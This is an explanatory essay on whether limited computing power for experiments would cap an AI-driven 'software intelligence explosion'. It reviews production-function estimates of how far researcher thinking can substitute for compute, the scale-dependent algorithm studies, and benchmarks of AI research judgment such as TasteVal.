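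In a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned their assumption that the first such AI would be a single machine. He thought several AIs might work as a team, each contributing its own expertise, as human researchers do. Current AI systems are closer to such a team, since one machine runs thousands of copies that share weights. But the hardware limit remains if a team large enough to do the research takes up the whole machine.

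Better algorithms could let the same chips run more copies. If the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed ability keeps falling to a third each year, a machine that can run one copy today could run nine after two years and 729 after six. With better chips as well, Genewein and colleagues estimate that costs fall at least fourfold a year, so computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Both calculations assume that past rates of progress will continue, but human researchers mostly achieved those rates with growing stocks of chips. A lab with a fixed stock of chips and a single AI researcher could not count on the same pace.

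Current models' use of computing power offers some evidence on whether the first AI researcher would fill the machine. Reasoning models do better when they think longer, and labs increasingly run many agents on one problem. But Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, some of the most ambitious work AI has done, used 1,000 agents for about 29 hours. If each agent needed as much hardware as a copy of the hypothetical model, together they would take up less than 1% of the example machine.

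That evidence is weaker for AI research, where agents can't check their attempts as quickly as they can check the steps of a proof. Nobody knows how much extra thinking would make up for weak judgment, or whether any amount would. The first system that can do all of AI research might manage it only by making thousands of attempts at each decision. One copy would then use the whole supercomputer, but later systems with the same ability would need less computing power, since the algorithms for running them could only improve.

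### Other uses for the chips

A lab is unlikely to give its whole machine to AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula for the number of copies that can include this choice:

number of copies = A × K × s / c

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power the lab uses to run models, s is the share of that power that goes to AI researchers, and c is the computing power needed to run one copy. Doubling either A or K doubles the number of copies. If the example machine could run 150,000 copies but only a fifth of its computing power were available for research, it could run 30,000 copies for research.

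Training the next model needs the same chips as running copies. If the lab used the entire machine to train a successor of the same size, it would have no AI researchers on that machine for 90 days. If it used half, it could run 75,000 copies, but training would take 180 days. The lab therefore has the full surplus only while it isn't training anything. Genewein and colleagues add that labs may spend much of their future computing power on research experiments or on simulations that generate training data, which would also leave less for running copies.

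AI researchers would compete with paying customers for chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A lab could turn customers away to make room for AI researchers, but it would lose income that pays for its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* made an early version of this point. An AI that didn't have to pay for its equipment could spend all its time improving itself, but labs have limited equipment, and an AI that has to pay its way must choose how to divide its time, as an investor chooses how to divide money.

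Paying customers may not continue to use most of the chips. Li and Bye calculated that serving paying users with just 20% of the computing power from chips made through 2027 would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers keep up their recent growth, their revenue will be about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Earning that much at current prices would take only about 4% to 8% of the chips' computing power. Falling prices would let customers use far more for the same money, but if demand does not keep up with supply, labs could have a great deal of computing power left to run AI researchers.

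Coding agents already use some of that capacity. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long on a fixed stock of chips. If agents took up 1% of a lab's computing power and their share doubled every month, they would need all of it in less than seven months.

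## Whether more thinking can replace more computing in research

AI labs test most new ideas in trial runs, which need chips. Suppose a lab replaces its thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers but keeps the same number of chips for experiments. The AI researchers will have far more ideas but won't be able to run any more trials, so most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

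The compute bottleneck objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that a shortage of computing power would limit how much extra AI labor could speed up research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much abundant AI labor would speed up their field. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said abundant labor would not bring enormous speedups because a backlog of tasks was already waiting for computing power.

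Even when the number of trials is fixed, researchers with more time to think can choose better ideas to test, design more informative trials and stop hopeless ones early. The objection therefore depends on how far thinking can replace trials.

### The production function

Economists study questions like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The usual one here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

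pace of progress = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the computing power available for experiments. L is cognitive labor, the thinking that human or AI researchers do. Both are set to 1 today, so the pace of progress also starts at 1. The weight w measures how much computing power matters at the start. If w is 0.5, increasing either input by 1% makes progress about 0.5% faster.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. Some authors report ρ, while others report the elasticity of substitution itself, σ (sigma). The conversion is:

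σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

An exponent of −1 therefore gives an elasticity of 0.5. An exponent of 0 gives an elasticity of 1, and the formula becomes C^w × L^(1−w).

If σ is below 1, extra labor can speed up research only up to a limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the pace is 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L), as if each advance took half a day of computing and half a day of thinking. Unlimited labor would eliminate the thinking time but not the computing time, so the lab could make at most twice as many advances. This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking as the part that the lab can speed up. For any σ below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

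| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A lab that reaches a ceiling of six times the normal pace would still make six years of progress in one year. Under this objection, an intelligence explosion would fizzle out only if ideas also get harder to find, so that each further gain takes more trials than the last. Progress would then slow once more labor could no longer raise the pace.

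### Epoch AI's case for the objection

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to progress. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* called that assumption most likely wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI wrote, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

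Epoch AI did not show its calculation, but the formula suggests one. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, 1% more labor initially speeds up progress by 0.5%. Once better algorithms let the lab run ten times as many AI researchers, another 1% speeds it up by only 0.27%. Better software then speeds up research only about half as much as it did at first, and the remaining ideas are harder to find.

Epoch AI also pointed out that, of the software fields it compared, AI had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and efficiency, each growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch AI acknowledged that it doesn't show whether thinking could replace them. Its other evidence was that researchers had automated much of their programming, first with code libraries and then with AI tools, without science speeding up dramatically. That point is weaker now that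 METR has estimated a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic and attributed much of it to AI.

Epoch AI called its own evidence low-quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more for AI research, but it still considered a software-only explosion unlikely by default. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* rejects the idea for similar reasons, citing shortages of experimental compute and real-world data.

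### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest answer. He had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research, where he expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1.

One of Davidson's reasons is that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Most studies measure what happens soon after a change in the amount of labor, but an elasticity of 1 fits long-run growth well. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that firms at first use additional workers badly, then invent production methods that suit them. Davidson expects fast-thinking AIs to reorganize research in days or weeks. But good research methods that need few trials may not exist, however fast the AIs think,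 and testing a new method may itself take trials.

Davidson also gives an extreme example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI researchers replace an experiment entirely by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson uses this only to show that substitution is possible in principle. It would be self-defeating on a fixed stock of chips, because the researchers run on chips too and would use far more operations than the experiment.

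Davidson's objection to extrapolating is stronger. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply labor by thousands or millions. By the formula, doubling labor makes progress 33% faster if σ is 0.5 and 41% faster if it is 1. These results are hard to distinguish in noisy data, yet a σ of 0.5 means the speed of progress can at most double, however much labor is added, while a σ of 1 implies no ceiling. This is an equally good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure of 0.7 and a confident claim that σ is close to 1.

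The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would produce smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, raising everyone to the level of the best employee would speed up progress as much as unlimited labor does in the formula at σ = 0.71.

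Better judgment can produce more useful results from the same chips, while adding researchers with the same judgment might not. If one trial in a hundred produces something useful, researchers who choose trials well enough to succeed one time in ten get ten times as many useful results from the same chips. The gain in this example can't exceed a hundredfold, because at that point every trial succeeds.

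Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things unlimited labor could do, such as optimizing every part of a lab's software. A washing machine factory would gain far less from similar work. His estimate is a judgment about a situation nobody has observed, and at least one of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected a much lower ceiling.

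In the production function, the scarcest input limits progress. Davidson suggests that AI research may instead offer several routes to progress, and a lab needs only one that works. It could improve the tools around a model, have models generate better training data, or learn from very small trials. To sustain an explosion, at least one route has to allow a lot of progress. Cunningham and colleagues explain how progress along a single route can produce only a temporary "growth spurt". If the programs that run on a lab's chips already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, AI researchers can at most double their efficiency. Likewise, if a model's cost is the sum of the costs of two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other eventually makes up nearly all of the cost.

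### Testing the formula against history

Greenblatt made a different criticism in a comment on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The formula treats labor and computing power alike, so if σ is low, adding computing power without adding labor should also stop helping. Greenblatt estimated that over the previous 13 years, computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown only 1,000 to 10,000 times. If σ were low, labor should have become the bottleneck during that period, but labs kept buying chips.

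Greenblatt also argued that the ceiling depends on an arbitrary starting point. Suppose a company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. With equal weights and σ at 0.71, the formula implies that no number of better researchers could make the company more than about six times as fast. Real labs surely exceed that limit by a wide margin. Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong for such a company, because its chips would mostly sit idle. Actual labs pay high salaries and their researchers still ask for more computing power, so he thinks neither researchers nor computing power is the only bottleneck now.

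Davidson accepted the historical argument as evidence that σ is above 0.83, if computing power is the right input. But the economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that computing power had also become much cheaper relative to wages. Labs would therefore have bought more of it per researcher unless computing power and researchers were perfect complements, which are useful only in fixed proportions. To estimate σ, we have to compare the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their prices.

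### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that the formula should count experiments rather than computing power, because a lab needs computing power to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same hardware, as well as twice as many AI researchers. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, whatever σ is. The ceilings in the table apply only when one input stays fixed, so they disappear if the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers.

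A skeptic can answer that cheap trials of last year's models do not help much with next year's. What a lab needs, on this view, are near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to its largest training runs. Davidson gives the example of trials that use 1% as much computing power as the largest run. The number a lab can afford is then:

near-frontier experiments = 100 × computing power for research / computing power for the largest training run

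A lab whose computing budget for research equals three of its largest training runs can run 300 trials at 1% of the size of one such run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it will probably use the gain to train a better model with the same number of operations. A trial at 1% of that size will then take as many operations as before, so the lab can still run only 300. More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the operations needed for research and for training by the same factor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

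The lab could avoid the problem for a while by training models that have the same abilities but need less and less computing power, because its trials would then need less too. This would give it more AI researchers, but not smarter ones.

Davidson replies to the skeptic that labs may be able to learn from trials that use smaller and smaller fractions of their computing power. He also says that over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and he sees no sign that they did.

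The second answer depends on whether the number also fell inside individual labs. One commenter noted that a lab spending a hundred times as much on each model could still put half of that amount into 500 trials at 0.1% of full size. Davidson thought labs had increased their largest runs faster than their total computing power, but he was not confident. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, enough for about 900 trials, each using 1% as much compute as its final training runs combined. A single year's figure doesn't show whether the number was rising or falling.

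Greenblatt's historical argument is also weaker against this version of the objection, as Davidson acknowledged, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by many orders of magnitude. Davidson was more impressed by another of Greenblatt's thought experiments, about a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees were aliens who thought ten times more slowly. The best of them were about as able as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company might progress a tenth as fast as OpenAI. If so, it would be surprising for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly OpenAI's current level. A skeptic would have to say that the aliens already had more chips than they could use.

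### What Davidson's 10 to 40% means

Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks, and calls this estimate very tentative. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, with no additional hardware.

If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, a 100,000-fold increase takes about ten and a half years. To get there in one year, a lab would have to average more than ten times that pace. With a σ of 0.71, it could not. With a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, it would need more than a thousand times today's labor, even before allowing for ideas that get harder to find. A thousandfold increase in effective compute in a year would be a dramatic acceleration, but it would not count toward Davidson's estimate.

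Davidson also says that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute bottlenecks are unlikely to matter early on. This understates the early effect of compute bottlenecks, because in the table, research with 1,000 times the labor is already three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

### What labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with an estimate from AI labs. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. A lab that wants to get its research done as cheaply as possible will use more computing power per employee, and the easier it is to replace thinking with computing, the bigger the change. If σ is 0.5, the lab will use 41% more per employee. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much, and if σ is 2.58, about six times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation:

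ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns proportional changes into differences. The data covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 firm-years (one company in one year) in all. Each company had its own constant to allow for lasting differences. The headcounts came from a business database that did not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu took prices from the cost of renting chips, and had to guess which chips each company was using.

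The estimate was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, thinking easily replaces computing power and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then considered that larger models might need larger experiments. They replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds the size of the company's training runs to the equation. This gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would add nothing without a matching increase in near-frontier experiments.

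| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so in that version the two inputs are complements and there is a ceiling, although with equal weights the ceiling would be above 300. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could also be 1.

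The two columns differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As computing power got cheaper relative to wages, labs spent a larger share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. But training runs grew so fast that near-frontier experiments, which are a fixed fraction of their size, became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a larger share on these experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

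Whitfill and Wu also considered what each case would mean for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, growth in AI labor can keep accelerating progress as long as it outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the ceiling limits research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next proportionally easier to find. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their formula keeps the number of experiments fixed as algorithms improve, so it leaves out Davidson's point about trials needing less computing power.

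### The missing data on research compute

Neither estimate of σ is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power the labs used for research. They had estimates of training compute and a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They estimated research compute by applying that ratio to every company in every year.

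The first regression therefore measures how training compute per employee changed as prices changed. But labs also trained larger models because larger models worked better. Counting the resulting growth in compute as a response to falling prices would make the estimate of σ too high. Whitfill and Wu warn that much of the variation in their data comes from labs scaling up training.

The assumption weakens the second estimate even more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input being studied. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the regression mostly explains changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

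The ratio is also uncertain. The news report implies that research took a quarter of OpenAI's combined research and training compute in 2024, whereas the other estimate for that year puts experiments at 90%. The definitions may differ, since the second figure counts all training that did not directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similarly high shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed the same since 2014, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

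### Later estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the weight of computing power instead of σ. If a lab divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending shows how much it contributes at the margin. They put this share at about two-thirds for computing power and one-third for researchers. Even at σ = 1, a thousand times the labor would then make research only 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times under equal weights. On this assumption, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of the returns to software research by a factor of three, putting them all below the level needed for acceleration.

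A larger weight on computing power also lowers the ceilings. If the weight is two-thirds, the ceiling falls from about 6 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83. A ceiling of 7.6 is too low for the explosion that Davidson defined, so his case depends on the weights as well as on σ.

By late 2026, researchers had not settled whether more thinking can replace more computing. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the computing power used to run AI researchers and leaves experiments to future work. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call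 the 2025 estimates inconclusive.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials in 2025, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking labs to run them. A lab would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. These trials would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

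The managers' answers would help to measure the weights but would be little help in measuring σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 33% to 41% faster for any σ between 0.5 and 1, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell those values apart. AI agents allow a much larger change. With a hundred times the labor, the formula predicts progress about 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 4 times at 0.71, 6 times at 0.83 and 10 times at 1. Agents that duplicated one another's work would also lower the result, so the lab would have to repeat the test with more computing power to see whether a shortage of trials was the cause.

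Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, labs can learn a lot from small runs, and a shortage of near-frontier experiments matters much less. But checking this at full scale takes a training run as large as today's largest, which very few organizations can afford.

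## What small experiments can and cannot discover

AI labs usually try an idea in small training runs before they risk a large one on it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 project, describes how a typical month might look. Team members debug their code in tiny runs, and each team does about one small run a week. The most promising ideas go on to larger and larger tests, and a few become part of the lab's next big model.

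Even a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run a huge number of tiny experiments, so its progress depends heavily on how well their results predict which ideas will work in large models.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scales

Some improvements save the same fraction of training compute at every size. If a method halves the operations needed to train both a tiny model and a giant one, a small run is enough to measure its value. Other improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows or shrinks as training runs get larger. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

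Before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and must store all the information it retains in a fixed-size summary. A transformer can access any previous token directly, using the stored keys and values described earlier.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. For each design, they fitted a curve that shows how prediction error falls as training compute rises:

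error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the number of operations in the training run, and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict text. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error falls, and was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a transformer needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Its advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as many to reach a lower level. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times for training runs of typical 2017 size, and 352 times for those of 2023.

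### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as how it represents the order of tokens or the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times.

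A transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so small runs can measure refinements like these quite well. The large gains came from two changes that depend on scale.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | yes |
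| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | treated as no |
| Together | about 3,360 times | |

A gain of 3,360 times is almost 12 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain to the two scale-dependent changes because those changes produced more than 10 of the doublings. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

The total is very uncertain because it extends the curves to runs with around a hundred thousand times as many operations as the largest of these experiments. Even with the curves fixed to a measured result, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times if the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain across that range. The study also left out training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success at tasks, and both have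 contributed a lot to recent progress.

### Where small runs mislead

The second change in the table corrected an error that later studies traced partly to the small models in OpenAI's experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the text should each grow about threefold.

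Small runs can also make a method look better than it is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which removing low-quality text from the training data helped when computing power was scarce, but removing nothing worked best when there was enough computing power. Small runs seem to understate the benefit of mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a fixed twofold gain, but two studies that Forethought cites estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains in large runs. Both studies found that the gain grows with scale.

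A lab can guard against some of these mistakes by testing each idea at several small sizes. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the old one in runs of 10¹⁸ operations, but gains on it as quickly as transformers gained on LSTMs. It would match the old one at about 10¹⁹ operations and be roughly 85 times as efficient at 10²⁶. A lab that tested it only at 10¹⁸ would reject it, but tests at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ as well would show its relative efficiency rising from 0.14 to 0.26 to 0.5, which is a good reason to try a larger run.

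Small experiments can't show the value of methods that do almost nothing below a certain model size. Reinforcement learning may be one of these methods, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can strengthen whatever led to success. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

AI companies now hold the data that would settle such questions. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion, argues for publishing it.

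### Computing power is not the whole explanation

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in computing power, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may account for most of the measured progress in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a similar link into a model of AI time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper tested this model by comparing smaller and larger members of two families of open models, which provides evidence about how training compute affects ability, but not about whether researchers need more chips to find new algorithms.

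More computing power alone could not have produced the transformer's gains, which depended on someone inventing the architecture. A lab that had stuck with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much computing power to match the transformer by 2023.

Inventing the transformer took little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. The example machine from earlier sections does that many operations in about a second. The transformer became far more valuable at larger scales, but it was already clearly better than earlier designs at the small scale where its inventors tested it.

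Barnett looked at 36 innovations behind two families of open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter made the same calculations run more efficiently and so needed almost no training runs, although some of these needed many chips to test. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

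These figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and most of the later tests in large models. A lab trying to find the next transformer would need computing power for all three. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing power, the amount used for each one was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, and the example machine could do only about 300 such projects in 90 days. But researchers tend to use whatever computing power they have, so the trend may overstate how much they need.

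Forethought thinks scale-dependent algorithms could make progress either slower or faster for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. They suggest progress would be slower than in the past, because some past progress came from growth in computing power. But today's much larger machines may also let researchers test ideas that nobody could have tested before. Measurements support the first argument, while the second is a guess about algorithms that nobody has found yet.

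### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also get more from a fixed number of experiments by choosing them well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They keep the tasks secret, but published the instructions for a similar one they did not use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose the 500 million that will best train a model with 33.5 million parameters.

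In each test, one model acted as the researcher, designing experiments and interpreting the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This kept differences in coding skill from affecting the comparison. Each researcher had 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task was the standard.

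If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, its efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is like giving the expert a chip 2.3 times as fast. This differs from giving the expert 2.3 times as many chips, because a faster chip allows more rounds of learning from earlier results.

The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models were quickly learning to match an expert's result sooner, but they were slower to improve on it.

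More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer before its next experiment, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Models have also become better at predicting results, which can make an experiment unnecessary. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

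TasteVal leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. The researcher does not choose the problem, and the scoring is quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. In *TASTE*, a separate test of judgment, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between paired AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for a coin toss.

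None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. But the human experts invented nothing fundamentally new either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to show that they can.

The tasks also use very small models, and an idea that works best at that size might not work on large ones. A large AI workforce could run many experiments this small. Half of the example machine has the computing power of about 49,000 H100s, and the other half could run 75,000 AI researchers. With an equal share of those H100s, each researcher could finish a project that needs 40 H100-hours about every two and a half days.

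Checking the results would be harder. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If 75,000 useless ideas each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 3,750 would go on to larger tests. TasteVal measures one researcher at a time, so it can't show how well a large workforce would filter out such results or how often its members would make the same discovery.

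### Computing power that AI has freed

AI can also make existing chips do more work by speeding up the programs that run on them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects several examples.

| System | What it improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (Google, 2025) | a program used in training Gemini | 23% faster |
| AlphaEvolve | the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centers | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power |
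| TTT-Discover (January 2026) | a program used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | more than 15% better than the best human version |
| autoresearch (March 2026) | the training of a small language model | about 11% less time |
| AI patches in the nanoGPT speedrun | a public contest to train a small model quickly | about 1% each |

Only the scheduling result saves computing power across a whole company. If Google had a million chips, the saving would be like adding 7,000 more. Speeding up one program by 23% shortens a training run by far less than 23%, because the program is only part of the run. If it took up a tenth of the run, the lab would save about 2% of the run's time.

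People had already improved the nanoGPT code a great deal, with training time falling from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. One human contribution, a training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and labs have since used it in much larger models. AI can gain much more on some other code, as with Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a small training program.

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents of a given ability can reach only the lower apples. If they work without people, the share of apples left is:

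apples left = h × e^(−r × x) + (1 − h)

Here h is the share of apples within reach, x is spending on agents, and r measures how fast they find apples. Suppose h is 0.4 and the first group of agents picks 25% of all the apples. Ten times as many agents would pick only 40%, and no number of them could pick more. A more capable model would raise h and start another burst of progress.

In this model, a huge workforce of identical AI researchers soon runs out of improvements, even if chips are plentiful. But the evidence behind it dates from April 2026 or earlier, and AI models have become much better at research since then. In TasteVal, the newest AI models submitted changes to the structure of a known method more often than older ones, which rarely did.

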